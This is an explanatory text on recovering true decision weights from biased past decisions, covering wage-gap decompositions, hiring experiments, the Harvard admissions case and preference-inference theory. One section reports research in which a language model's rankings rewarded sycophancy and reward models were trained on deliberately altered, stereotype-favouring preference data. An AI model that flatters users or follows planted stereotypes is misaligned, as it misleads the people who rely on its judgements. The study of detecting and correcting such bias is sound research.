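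### The argument over wage gaps

Labour economists have faced the same choice since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published methods for dividing a pay gap into a part explained by qualifications and a part left over. Economists often treat the leftover part as an estimate of discrimination. To calculate it, they have to say what weight a qualification would carry if there were no discrimination. If β* is that weight and both groups start from the same base pay, then

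pay gap = (X̄ₘ − X̄_f)·β* + X̄ₘ·(βₘ − β*) + X̄_f·(β* − β_f).

X̄ₘ and X̄_f are men's and women's average years of experience, and βₘ and β_f are what men and women actually earn for each year of experience. The first term is the explained part. The second is how much men are overpaid relative to the standard, and the third is how much women are underpaid.

Suppose everyone earns a base of £10 an hour. Men average 10 years of experience and earn an extra £1.00 for each year, while women average 5 years and earn an extra £0.40. Men's average pay is therefore £20 and women's is £12, a gap of £8.

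| Fair value of a year's experience | Explained by experience | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| £1.00 (men's) | £5.00 | £3.00 |
| £0.70 (midpoint) | £3.50 | £4.50 |
| £0.40 (women's) | £2.00 | £6.00 |

The unexplained part doubles between the first row and the last, although the wages are the same in every row. Using men's weight assumes that, without discrimination, employers would pay women as they now pay men, while using women's weight assumes that employers would pay men as they now pay women. Oaxaca calculated the result both ways and treated the two answers as a range.

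In 1988 David Neumark proposed deriving the standard from a theory of how employers behave. He argued that if employers care only about the proportion of men and women in each type of job, the right weights are those from a single regression on both groups together. This is better than choosing the standard arbitrarily if his assumption about employers' motives is true.

But Neumark's pooled regression leaves out sex, so it has the omitted-variable problem described earlier. With equal numbers of men and women, and a standard deviation of 4 years of experience within each sex, the pooled weight on experience in this example is about £0.95, because experience partly stands in for being a man. The unexplained part falls to about £3.24. Adding sex to the regression brings the weight back to £0.70 and the unexplained part to £4.50, but the economist then needs another reason to regard that average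 of the two groups' weights as fair.

### Experiments on employers

Experiments with invented applications avoid a weakness of past records, in which men and women with equal grades may differ in ways nobody recorded.

Quadlin (2018), in *The mark of a woman's record*, submitted 2,106 job applications that varied in grade average, gender and college major. Grades made little difference for men, while women benefited from moderate grades but not from high ones. Fortune (2018) reports that employers called back 16 per cent of men with the highest grades and 9 per cent of women with the same grades. Among mathematics majors with top grades, they called back 25 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women.

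Fortune also points out that men with the lowest grades had a callback rate of about 11.7 per cent, higher than that of women with the highest grades. This 2.7-point difference could easily be chance. If Quadlin divided the applications evenly between the sexes and among at least three grade levels, each rate comes from about 350 applications at most. The 7-point gap between top-grade men and top-grade women is too large to dismiss as chance.

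Callbacks for women rose with grades and then fell, so a single weight cannot describe how these employers treated women's grades. A straight line fitted through this pattern can be almost flat, which would suggest that employers ignored women's grades when they were penalising the best ones. Coding grades in bands, as GRADE did, would reveal the peak.

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés, varying both the quality of the résumé and whether the name sounded Black or white. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black-sounding names. Researchers often take this to mean that employers give Black applicants less credit for the same credentials.

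The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A better résumé raised the callback rate by about 1.8 percentage points more for applicants with white-sounding names, but each of the four callback rates is based on roughly 1,200 résumés, so the margin of error on that difference is about 3 points. The experiment is strong evidence that names affected callbacks, but determining whether better credentials helped the two groups differently would take a much larger sample.

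### Criteria that shift to fit the candidate

Quadlin also surveyed 261 hiring managers to find out why employers had responded as they did. According to Ohio State University, the managers valued competence and commitment in men but favoured women they saw as likeable. They tended to see moderate achievers as sociable and outgoing, and were more sceptical of women with top grades. If so, employers were judging men and women by different criteria, not just giving them different credit for the same one.

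In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman, who was either streetwise or well educated, for the job of police chief. Evaluators rated whichever credentials the man had as more important for the job, but did not do the same for the woman. They did not think the man had better qualities than a woman with the same record. In one experiment, evaluators committed to the criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

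Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner reported a related pattern in college admissions in *Processes in Racial Discrimination* (2002). Their participants judged Black or white applicants whose credentials were strong, weak or mixed. Participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice discriminated mainly when the credentials were mixed, and they weighed the conflicting evidence in ways that justified their decisions. Mixed credentials, such as strong test scores and weak school grades, let an evaluator choose which to emphasise.

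The police chief result has not held up well. A much larger 2020 replication, which combined materials from the 2005 study and a 2007 follow-up, found results that were in many ways the opposite of the originals. Male evaluators favoured the female candidate overall, especially if the researchers had first led them to feel objective. Participants who saw themselves as highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited the woman. Only female evaluators showed the original preference for the man, and that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

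The original samples were small, so the first result may have been a fluke. Attitudes may also have changed in 15 years. Or participants may have guessed the purpose of the experiment and not wanted to look sexist. The replication offers some support for this last explanation, because people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman. Real selectors don't usually know they are being tested, so the replication does not rule out shifting criteria in real hiring. But it does mean that nobody should assume the shift happens, or that it favours men, without evidence about the selectors in question.

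If selectors behave this way, an ordinary model can easily miss it. Suppose a job calls for education and street experience, and each applicant has or lacks each. The panel gives a woman one point for each credential. It gives a man two points if he has at least one, because it decides that only his better credential matters.

| Credentials | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
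| One of the two | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

If all four combinations of credentials are equally common, a linear model fitted to the women gives each credential a weight of 1. A model fitted to the men gives the same weights and adds half a point for every man. Half the men actually gain a full point and the other half gain nothing, but the fitted models are the same as if the criteria were identical and every man received a half-point bonus.

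The weights themselves go wrong if one credential is more common than the other among the men. Suppose 50 per cent of the men have only street experience, 10 per cent have only education, 20 per cent have both and 20 per cent have neither. The model fitted to the men now gives street experience a weight of 1.36 and education a weight of 0.64. An analyst would conclude that the panel valued street experience about twice as highly as education, although it gave 2 points to a man with only education and 2 points to a man with only street experience.

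An analyst who suspects this can add a term for having both credentials. Its weight would be zero in the women's model and −2 in the men's, since a second credential adds nothing for a man. With dozens of criteria, there are too many combinations to test them all, so it is more practical to fix the criteria and their weights before anyone reads the applications.

### Changing a weight that someone can see

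When a model's features have clear meanings, people can at least spot a weight that contradicts their aims. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. Developers usually fit the reward model to judgements of which answers are better, and those judgements can be biased in the same way as admission decisions.

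Gaebler and colleagues started with the constitution in which Anthropic, an AI company, describes how its Claude models should behave. They turned it into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them. Three other language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, scored sets of candidate answers on these items. Each model also ranked the answers by how well they followed the constitution, choosing the best one, then the best of the rest, and so on. The researchers then looked for the item weights that best predicted each model's rankings. In their formula, an answer's chance of being chosen is proportional to e raised to the power of its weighted score.

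One item measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Because the work may deserve praise, the grader removed signs of the user's opinion from each question, compared the original answer with a new answer to the edited question, and scored how far the original verdict had moved towards what the user wanted.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's preference for sycophancy appeared as a single labelled weight, so Gaebler and colleagues could add a penalty that reversed it. In a model built on text embeddings, the preference would be spread over hundreds of numbers that nobody can interpret.

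They trained the language models on answers chosen with the new weights, then asked the models to rate pieces of writing out of five, once with a user who liked the piece and once with a user who disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The difference also shrank for written arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the sycophancy scores contained errors.

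The positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma preferred sycophancy itself, because agreement with the user could have stood in for some good quality that none of the 89 items measured, just as "she" stood in for public service in the earlier example. Either way, the developers had reason to change the weight, because they did not want to reward sycophancy. They had to choose the size of the penalty themselves, by trying several and observing how the trained models behaved. A university can't see the effects of changing a weight as quickly.

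### Sign constraints

Correcting weights one at a time depends on somebody noticing each mistake. Gaebler and colleagues also tried a more general safeguard. They constrained the model so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones could not have positive weights, except for two items about political arguments, where neither direction is clearly right. The results were similar to those of the unconstrained models.

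These constraints only work for features where more is always better or always worse. Gaebler and colleagues scored excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate items because the best point on a single scale from harsh to soft would lie between the two extremes. An employer with Quadlin's data could code grades in bands and require that a higher band never lower the score. This would stop the model from ranking women with top grades below women with moderate grades, but it would not give women with top grades the credit that men with top grades received.

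In the public service example, when service and test scores were correlated, a 5-point male advantage gave service a weight of −0.25 and the test a weight of 1.625, although both should have been 1. If the analyst forbids negative weights, the best fit gives service a weight of 0 and the test a weight of 1.5. Both weights are closer to 1, but an applicant still gets no credit for public service. By itself, a sign constraint moves a wrong-signed weight only as far as zero. Gaebler and colleagues had to add a penalty to make the weight on sycophancy clearly negative.

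A second experiment by Gaebler and colleagues suggests that the choice of features can matter more than sign constraints. Language models recommended one of two jobs to a person with a man's or a woman's name. Women held at least 90 per cent of positions in one occupation and at most 10 per cent in the other. As the researchers altered more of the preference judgements to favour the stereotypical job, language models trained with ordinary neural reward models increasingly followed the stereotype. Those trained with rubric-based rewards changed little, with or without sign constraints. The researchers attribute this to the rubric, which could record that an answer treated men and women differently, but not which of them it favoured.

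The comparison was slightly uneven. The researchers fitted the rubric weights to 200 job judgements, some of them altered, and to unaltered rankings from three other tasks, but they retrained the neural reward models on 400 job judgements alone. The unaltered rankings may therefore explain some of the rubric's stability.

Sign constraints have no effect on a weight that has the right sign but the wrong size. With a 3-point male advantage, the weight on public service was 0.4 when it should have been 1, and a rule against negative weights would not change it. Most of the other distortions in this section would also satisfy the rule: the inflated weight on economics degrees, the 0.4 for women's grades, and the 1.36 and 0.64 for police credentials. As Dawes's random weights showed, a model can predict well with the right signs and the wrong sizes, so an institution might see good overall predictions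 and believe the constraint had solved the problem. It could also cap a weight, for instance by ruling that no major may count for more than one point, but it would have to justify that figure with something other than the decisions it was trying to correct.

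## When a listed criterion is itself shaped by bias

A panel can weight every criterion sensibly and still treat a group unfairly if discrimination has already affected the values it is weighing. A feature is tainted if it looks legitimate but discrimination shaped its recorded values. For example, a reader who rates applicants' character may mark one group down, so that the ratings misstate what those applicants are like. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) calls this gap between a recorded feature and what it stands for a measurement error. A count of calculus courses can be tainted even when it is accurate, because an applicant may have taken only one term if the schools open to their group offered little more.

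### A biased rating and an unequal past

These two diagrams show the difference. An arrow means that one thing affects another.

Biased rating: group → recorded rating ← character → true quality

Unequal past: group → courses on offer → calculus taken → true quality

A biased reader changes an applicant's rating but not the applicant's character, so group has no effect on true quality in that case. A shortage of courses does affect true quality, at least if quality means readiness for an engineering degree.

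Two hypothetical schools each have applicants from two equally large groups, A and B. The first school's panel adds a test score to a character rating. The groups have equally good test scores and character, but readers take one point off the character rating of everyone in group B. The second school's panel adds the test score to the number of terms of calculus an applicant has taken, and applicants in group B have taken one term fewer on average. Each term leaves a student one point better prepared, and this school defines true quality as preparation. Neither panel considers group when it adds up the score, and test scores are unrelated to everything else.

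| Model | Test | Rating or calculus | Being in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's scores, all features (either school) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Panel's scores, rating or calculus left out (either school) | 1 | – | −1 |
| True quality, school with the biased rating | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| True quality, school that counts calculus | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An analyst has only the panel's scores, which give the same weights at both schools. The schools differ in the last two rows, which nobody can calculate without a measure of true quality. Applicants in group B deserve an extra point at the school with the biased rating, but not at the other school, because its calculus count is accurate.

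The school should therefore repair the biased rating, either by adding the point back or by having someone rate the files again without knowing the applicants' groups. If it can do neither, it should give the rating less weight. The panel gives it a weight of 1, but its weight is 0.8 in a model of true quality that leaves out group.

Adding a point at the other school would overstate how well prepared group B is, and those students would arrive a term behind. The school could teach them the missing term. It could also select for potential by comparing the calculus each applicant took with the calculus available to them, so that two terms out of two would count for more than two out of four. That would change the definition of true quality, which is a decision about the school's purpose.

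The example also shows why the choice of control variables is contentious. Including the biased rating reduces the coefficient on group to zero, which hides the bias. Leaving out calculus makes the coefficient −1, so a panel that treated everyone alike appears to have penalised group B.

Real ratings may combine both problems. Suppose the one-point gap in character ratings is 0.4 points of real difference and 0.6 points of bias. The estimated penalty is 0 with the rating in the model and 1 point without it, so the true penalty of 0.6 points is between the two estimates. But if group B actually had better character, the bias would have to be larger than 1 point to produce the same gap, and both estimates would be too low.

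### Harvard's personal rating

The best-documented dispute of this kind is the lawsuit that Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group opposed to race-conscious admissions, brought against Harvard in 2014. Two economists fitted models to the same records, Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University for SFFA and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, for Harvard. They disagreed most about the personal rating, a score Harvard's admissions officers gave for qualities such as likeability, courage and kindness.

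The US Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights investigated Harvard more than 30 years ago, before the lawsuit, according to *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* (2023). The office found no sign that Harvard used a quota, although Harvard admitted white applicants at a higher rate than Asian Americans whose academic qualifications were similar.

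Harvard's readers score each application on academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal qualities, and score the letters from teachers and the school counsellor. Most applicants also meet a former student, who gives separate ratings. The best score is 1. For personal qualities, readers were to give a 2 for "very strong" and a 3 for "generally positive". The personal rating is closely related to admission. Among white applicants, 84 per cent of those admitted had a personal rating of 2 or better, against 18 per cent of those rejected.

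The table gives the percentage of applicants who scored 2 or better, from figures in Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2022), *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions*. Arcidiacono was SFFA's expert witness and Kinsler its consultant, though SFFA did not fund the paper. It covers six years of applicants from within the United States, excluding athletes, the children of alumni and some other special categories. The top tenth is ranked by grades and test scores.

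| Rating | White, all | Asian American, all | White, top tenth | Asian American, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 45.3 | 60.2 | 97.2 | 98.1 |
| Extracurricular | 24.4 | 28.2 | 33.1 | 38.0 |
| First teacher's letter | 30.4 | 30.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 |
| Second teacher's letter | 27.1 | 27.4 | 47.1 | 41.9 |
| Counsellor's letter | 25.3 | 25.1 | 44.6 | 38.3 |
| Personal, by alumni interviewer | 49.9 | 50.3 | 65.0 | 63.6 |
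| Personal, by admissions officer | 21.3 | 17.6 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

Overall, Harvard admitted 5.1 per cent of these Asian American applicants and 4.9 per cent of the white ones, so the raw rates show no penalty. In the top tenth by academic record, however, it admitted 12.7 per cent of Asian Americans and 15.3 per cent of white applicants. An analyst who adjusted only for academic record would find a gap and have to ask whether the other ratings justified it.

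### Two models of the same files

Both economists used logistic regression. The table summarises their main choices.

| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | left out of the preferred model | included |
| Athletes, legacies and other special categories | left out | included |
| Admission years | pooled, with some weights allowed to vary by year | a separate model for each year |
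| Interactions between features | included | not included |
| Effect of being Asian American, without the personal rating | about −1 percentage point | a significant penalty |
| Effect of being Asian American, with the personal rating | a penalty, more than half as large as without it | very slightly negative, not statistically significant |

A penalty of one percentage point is substantial because Harvard admitted only about one in twenty of these applicants. Arcidiacono and colleagues calculate that treating Asian American applicants as white would have raised their average chance of admission by 19 per cent.

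The special categories are recruited athletes, legacies (the children of alumni), applicants with links to donors, and the children of staff. In *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard*, Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2019) found that they made up over 43 per cent of the white students Harvard admitted, but less than 16 per cent of the African American, Asian American or Hispanic students. Arcidiacono left these applicants out of his estimate of the penalty because Harvard judged them differently, and because more than 97 per cent of Asian American applicants were in none of these categories. One reason to include them is that they compete for the same places as everyone else, but doing so shrinks his estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points.

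Pooling the years gives more precise estimates but can hide real changes in what Harvard wanted. For instance, Harvard may be more inclined to admit future humanities students in a year when few apply. Arcidiacono allowed for this by letting the weights on intended subject, sex and some other features vary from year to year. With separate models, each year's estimate has a margin of error about 2.4 times as large as the pooled one, so a real penalty could easily look like chance in any single year. Averaging the six estimates recovers most of the lost precision. Pooling alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the experts reached different answers.

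In his rebuttal report for the court, Arcidiacono also objected that Card had included applicants with no realistic chance of admission, which tends to obscure penalties and preferences. Suppose a penalty cuts the odds of admission by a fifth. An applicant with a 50 per cent chance drops to about 44 per cent, while one with a 1 per cent chance drops to 0.8 per cent. Adding many applicants with almost no chance brings the average drop close to zero, although the weight on group is the same.

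The personal rating mattered more than any of these choices. Even Card's model showed a significant penalty once the rating was removed. In his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Card argued that the rating was an important factor in admissions decisions and that leaving it out was unjustified. He also argued that Harvard looked for "distinguishing excellences" in many areas besides academic work, and that white and Asian American applicants differed on average in many of them. On this view, a model without the rating has omitted-variable bias, as does a model of the invented school that leaves out calculus.

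Arcidiacono and colleagues argue that race influenced Harvard's personal rating. Every model they fitted to the rating showed a penalty for Asian Americans, although Asian Americans were stronger on the other recorded characteristics associated with a high personal rating. Among applicants at the same academic level, African Americans were the most likely to get a high personal rating, followed by Hispanic, white and Asian American applicants. The order is the same for the overall rating, and Harvard acknowledged that readers could consider race when assigning it.

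This is good evidence that race affected the personal rating in some way, but weaker evidence that readers marked Asian Americans down relative to white applicants. If readers had raised the ratings of African American and Hispanic applicants and treated the other two groups alike, white and Asian American applicants would still be at the bottom, and a real difference between them could determine which group was last.

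Arcidiacono and colleagues also warn that accepting the personal rating as a control gives institutions "a blueprint for how to discriminate", since anyone could create a rating that penalises a group and then control for it. They are right that a university shouldn't be able to clear itself this way, but the argument applies to any subjective rating, even an accurate one, so it can't show that this rating was biased.

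Their other main argument concerns factors missing from the data. Their model fits unusually well, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit for yes-or-no decisions) of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 in an earlier study of elite colleges. They think this makes it unlikely that a missing factor would overturn the result. They add that groups stronger on recorded qualities are usually stronger on unrecorded ones too, in which case the true penalty would be larger than their estimate.

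Even if the model fits well, a modest missing factor could account for the penalty, which is small compared with the effects of grades and other ratings. A group that is strong in one area is also not always strong in others. These Asian American applicants had much better academic ratings than white applicants but lower athletic ones, so their academic strength is an uncertain guide to how they compared in personal qualities.

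### What the courts decided

Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard on all counts in 2019. According to Cornerstone Research, the consultancy that supported Card, she sided with him on nearly all points of method. But she accepted that Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than their other recorded characteristics would predict, and thought that slight implicit bias and teachers' and counsellors' recommendations might each be part of the reason. She was not persuaded by the evidence that Harvard had intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2020.

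In 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the result and held that Harvard's use of race in admissions was unlawful. *The Disparate Impacts of College Admissions Policies on Asian American Applicants* describes the Court as ruling that Harvard had engaged in unconstitutional racial balancing by holding the Asian American share of admitted students at about 20 per cent, which Harvard denied. An economist cannot use a steady share from year to year to decide whether the personal rating belongs in a regression, though it might suggest that a university is managing the numbers.

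The Court also cited a finding that Harvard's consideration of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 per cent. That figure compares Harvard's actual decisions with those it would have made if it had ignored race, when some places would have gone to white and Asian American applicants instead of African American and Hispanic ones. Arcidiacono's 19 per cent compares Asian American applicants with similar white applicants. The Court could rule against Harvard without deciding whether Arcidiacono's comparison was right, and it did not choose between the two experts' models.

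### Tainted variables in American law

Courts had considered tainted variables long before the Harvard case, mostly in disputes about pay and promotion. In 1977, in *James v. Stockham Valves*, a federal appeals court criticised an Alabama manufacturer for controlling for skill level and merit ratings in a study of its workers' pay, since discrimination could have affected both. In 1989, another appeals court allowed the State University of New York at New Paltz to control for academic rank in a case about women's pay, because the women had not shown that the university's decisions about rank were biased. Under that approach, an employer may control for a suspect variable unless there is evidence that bias affected it. As at Harvard, such evidence can be hard to get.

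A different legal problem arises when a feature is recorded accurately but the job does not justify using it. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which kept out most of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance in the jobs and held the rule unlawful, whatever the company had intended. *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources* quotes the Court's description of such requirements as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups.

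In *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues use *Griggs* to illustrate included-variable bias, the error that comes from controlling for something that should not count. In their simplified version, nobody without a diploma gets promoted, and those with one have a chance that rises steadily with experience, from 0 to 100 per cent. Suppose 70 per cent of white employees and 30 per cent of Black employees have diplomas, and the distribution of experience is the same in both groups. The company promotes 35 per cent of white employees and 15 per cent of Black employees. A regression that controls only for experience shows the full gap of 20 percentage points, but also controlling for diplomas reduces the estimated effect of race to zero.

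Both regressions are correct, but they address different legal questions. The first tests for disparate treatment and shows none, because the company did not use race itself, while the second tests for disparate impact and shows it in the diploma rule. The Harvard experts were arguing about intentional discrimination. A biased personal rating would have mattered there because Harvard's own staff produced it.

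Even in a treatment case, controlling for everything can hide the discrimination, as in the earlier example of the all-male club. Jung and colleagues point out that a regression that controlled for neighbourhood would not detect redlining, the historical practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

### Replacing the controls with a measure of risk

Most features are harder to classify than the diploma in *Griggs* because they contain both legitimate information and bias. The legal scholar Ian Ayres, who named included-variable bias, proposed including such features but capping their weights at a level the institution could justify. Jung and colleagues point out that these caps are hard to determine and defend. Their alternative, risk-adjusted regression, bases each feature's influence on how well it predicts an outcome.

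The researchers tested this method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they suspect of carrying a weapon. The researchers used the results of frisks to estimate each person's probability of carrying a weapon from all the recorded features, including race. They then compared how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated probability.

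| What the comparison adjusts for | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 times |
| All recorded features | about 1.2 times |
| Estimated probability of carrying a weapon | about 2 times |

Adjusting for all features made the disparity look small because officers often gave reasons such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but were poor predictors of a weapon. Controlling for these reasons treats officers' reliance on them as justified. Risk adjustment counts them only to the extent that they predict a weapon. The disparity is then larger than the raw one because the white people whom police stopped were more likely to be armed. An estimated 2.7 per cent of them had a weapon, compared with 1.5 per cent of the Black people and 1.7 per cent of the Hispanic people stopped.

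Jung and colleagues also tried the method on artificial stops, in which race had no direct influence on frisks but officers responded poorly to risk. The true risk-adjusted odds of being frisked were 1.6 times higher for Black than for white pedestrians. The regression with all the features found almost no difference, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figure.

The estimated risks could still be wrong, because officers see things they do not write down. The method therefore ends with a sensitivity analysis, which tests how large such errors would have to be to change the conclusion. In the earlier version of the work, the researchers assumed a hidden factor that could triple both a person's odds of being frisked and their odds of carrying a weapon. Even under that assumption, Black and Hispanic people were more likely to be frisked than white people of equal risk.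 To judge whether tripling was severe enough, they had hidden 20 important variables in the artificial data and confirmed that the resulting range still contained the true disparity.

The later version needs only one number, ε, the average gap between people's true and estimated risks. A computer searches for the largest and smallest disparities possible for a given ε, considering only risks consistent with the rate at which officers found weapons. In a simulation with severe hidden factors, ε was 0.7 percentage points, which is large when only about 1.7 per cent of the people stopped carry a weapon. The citywide result was more robust to such errors than the results for separate areas. In the precincts where nearly everyone stopped was non-white, an error of 0.7 points could have reversed the disparity.

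Risk adjustment works best when people agree on the goal and can measure it. A frisk is supposed to find weapons, and the officer either finds one or doesn't. Harvard has no single outcome that measures whether an admission was good. An analyst could use college grades, but they reflect little of a student's courage or kindness. If Harvard may legitimately value those qualities, the adjustment would omit part of what Harvard was selecting for.

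### Did the personal rating track real differences?

A simpler sensitivity check on the Harvard data is to work out how large a real difference in personal qualities would have to be to explain the ratings. Harvard's own research office found that Asian Americans scored a little more than 0.1 standard deviations below white applicants on the personal rating, a gap it could not explain statistically. A real difference of that size would be small, and nothing in the records rules it out. The difference would have to be larger if Arcidiacono is right that Asian Americans' other strengths should have given them higher personal ratings than white applicants.

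The alumni interviews are some of the best evidence against a real difference between the groups. Interviewers met the applicants and gave high personal ratings to almost equal shares of both groups, even in the top academic tenth. Admissions officers made most of their judgements from the file. However, interviewers had only one conversation to judge from, while officers read essays and several letters, so the two ratings may have measured different things.

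The letters give Harvard some support. In the top tenth, white applicants were 16 per cent more likely than Asian Americans to have a strong counsellor's letter, and 8 to 12 per cent more likely to have a strong teacher's letter. The gap in the personal rating was 33 per cent, so the letters could explain part of it. But the letters could be biased too. If teachers described equally kind students differently according to race, an officer who read the letters fairly would reproduce that bias in the personal rating. The letters were also scored by Harvard's readers, whose own possible bias is in question, so these figures are not independent evidence.

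Within each racial group, applicants with better academic records also tended to have better personal ratings. That counts against the idea that high-achieving applicants were less appealing as people, but it cannot show how personal ratings compared between two groups with the same academic record.

The records are not enough to answer the question, because they contain each reader's score but no separate measure of the applicant's kindness or courage. New readers could score a sample of files with names and other signs of race removed, as Leeds did with its medical applicants, to show whether knowing an applicant's race changed the rating. If the gap disappeared, it probably came from the original readers. If it remained, it could come from real differences or from how teachers had written about their students.

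## What must be assumed to recover the true weights

Harvard's records could not show whether a gap in ratings came from bias in the readers or from differences among the applicants. Every weight in a model of past decisions is ambiguous in the same way, because it may reflect the true criteria, bias, or both. More decisions of the same kind will not resolve this. To recover the true criteria, an analyst has to assume something about how the decisions departed from them.

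### Two committees with the same record

Suppose two schools have scored identical sets of applicants on a test result T and public service S. At both schools, the recorded scores follow

Y' = T + 0.4S.

At one school, a point of service adds 0.4 points to true quality, and the committee judged it correctly. At the other, a point of service adds a full point, and the committee undervalued it for men and women alike. Both schools have the same files and scores, so any calculation on them gives the same result.

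In general,

fitted weight = true weight + bias in the weight,

and the decisions reveal only the left-hand side. Whatever true weight someone proposes, some amount of bias makes the equation hold. Statisticians say that such a weight is not identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not fix it uniquely.

Adding sex to the model would not help, because both committees treat men and women alike. Holding group constant worked in the earlier examples only because the bias there depended on group alone.

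### Any goals fit any decisions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a far more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study how to infer what people want from what they do, and they model a person in two parts. A reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, the complete list of what the person does in each situation. The planner therefore contains the person's skill, biases and mistakes, and any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π is an explanation of the behaviour.

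The observer in the theorem already knows the policy π perfectly, as if an analyst knew how a committee would decide on every possible file. Even then, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof chooses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Drawing on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an observer does to serve the unknown goals, the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss for some possible goals.

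Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when faced with results like this, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find three absurd or extreme explanations that are about as short as any can be. In admissions terms, the committee might want nothing and decide as it does regardless, want exactly the decisions it makes and never err, or want the opposite of every decision it makes and always err.

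Each of these needs little more than a description of the decisions. No other explanation can be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces the decisions, so it must contain that description too. A realistic explanation must also specify the size of each bias, which probably makes it longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally and call it a conjecture. They do prove that reversing both the goals and the planner hardly changes an explanation's length. Explaining the decisions by a committee that wants good students and usually finds them is therefore about as simple as explaining them by one that wants bad students and usually fails to find them.

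An analyst who treats fitted weights as the true criteria in effect assumes that the committee never errs. This is the simplest explanation of the decisions, so a preference for simplicity favours the conclusion that there was no bias.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem allows no assumptions about the planner, but people who study admissions do not need to be so strict. They can safely assume that a committee does not want the worst students, which rules out the reversed committee. This assumption does not separate the two committees that scored public service at 0.4, because both have sensible aims, and true weights of 0.4 and 1 both satisfy a sign constraint.

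The theorem is also about what deciders want, but true quality is partly a fact about the applicants. A school can get evidence of that quality from sources besides the committee's behaviour.

Modest assumptions can also make an experiment informative. The tutors at Leeds scored some forms with the names blacked out. An observer who assumes that a name has no bearing on merit can treat a difference between blind and open scores as bias. Without any assumptions, the observer would learn only how tutors behave in one more situation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and hope that a few minimal ones will let an analyst infer the rest from data. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) compare them to labelled examples in machine learning and write that learning values from behaviour "must be at least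 semi-supervised".

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) shows how assuming a specific bias can change the preferences an analyst infers. In one experiment, a simulated person walks around a small grid of restaurants and eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. An analyst who treats every departure from the best choice as random noise would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues instead assumed that people overvalue whatever they can have soon, and estimated the person's preferences together with the strength of this bias. They found a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café. That conclusion is far from certain, and it depends on having assumed the right bias.

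### Known error rates

If a school has recorded only acceptances and rejections, an analyst can correct them by assuming known error rates. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give each group two rates. Call them m, the share of qualified members whom the panel rejected, and f, the share of unqualified members whom it accepted. If q is the true share of qualified people in the group, then

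recorded acceptance rate = (1 − m)·q + f·(1 − q),

which rearranges to

q = (recorded rate − f)/(1 − m − f).

Suppose the panel rejected 30 per cent of qualified women and accepted no unqualified ones. If it accepted 35 per cent of all women, the true share of women who were qualified is 0.35/0.7 = 0.50.

The same formula can correct the weights if errors are equally common among qualified women, whatever their features. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) make this assumption in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. Suppose half the women have high grades and half have low grades, and the panel accepted 63 per cent of those with high grades and 7 per cent of those with low grades. The corrected figures are 90 and 10 per cent, so the effect of a high grade rises from 0.56 to 0.80.

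Wang and colleagues make the correction during fitting by changing how much records count. In this example, a rejected woman's record counts once as a rejection. An accepted woman's record counts 1.43 times as an acceptance and minus 0.43 times as a rejection. A qualified woman has a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, so on average her record counts once as an acceptance (0.7 × 1.43) and not at all as a rejection (0.3 − 0.7 × 0.43). With enough records, the model learns what it would have learned from correct labels.

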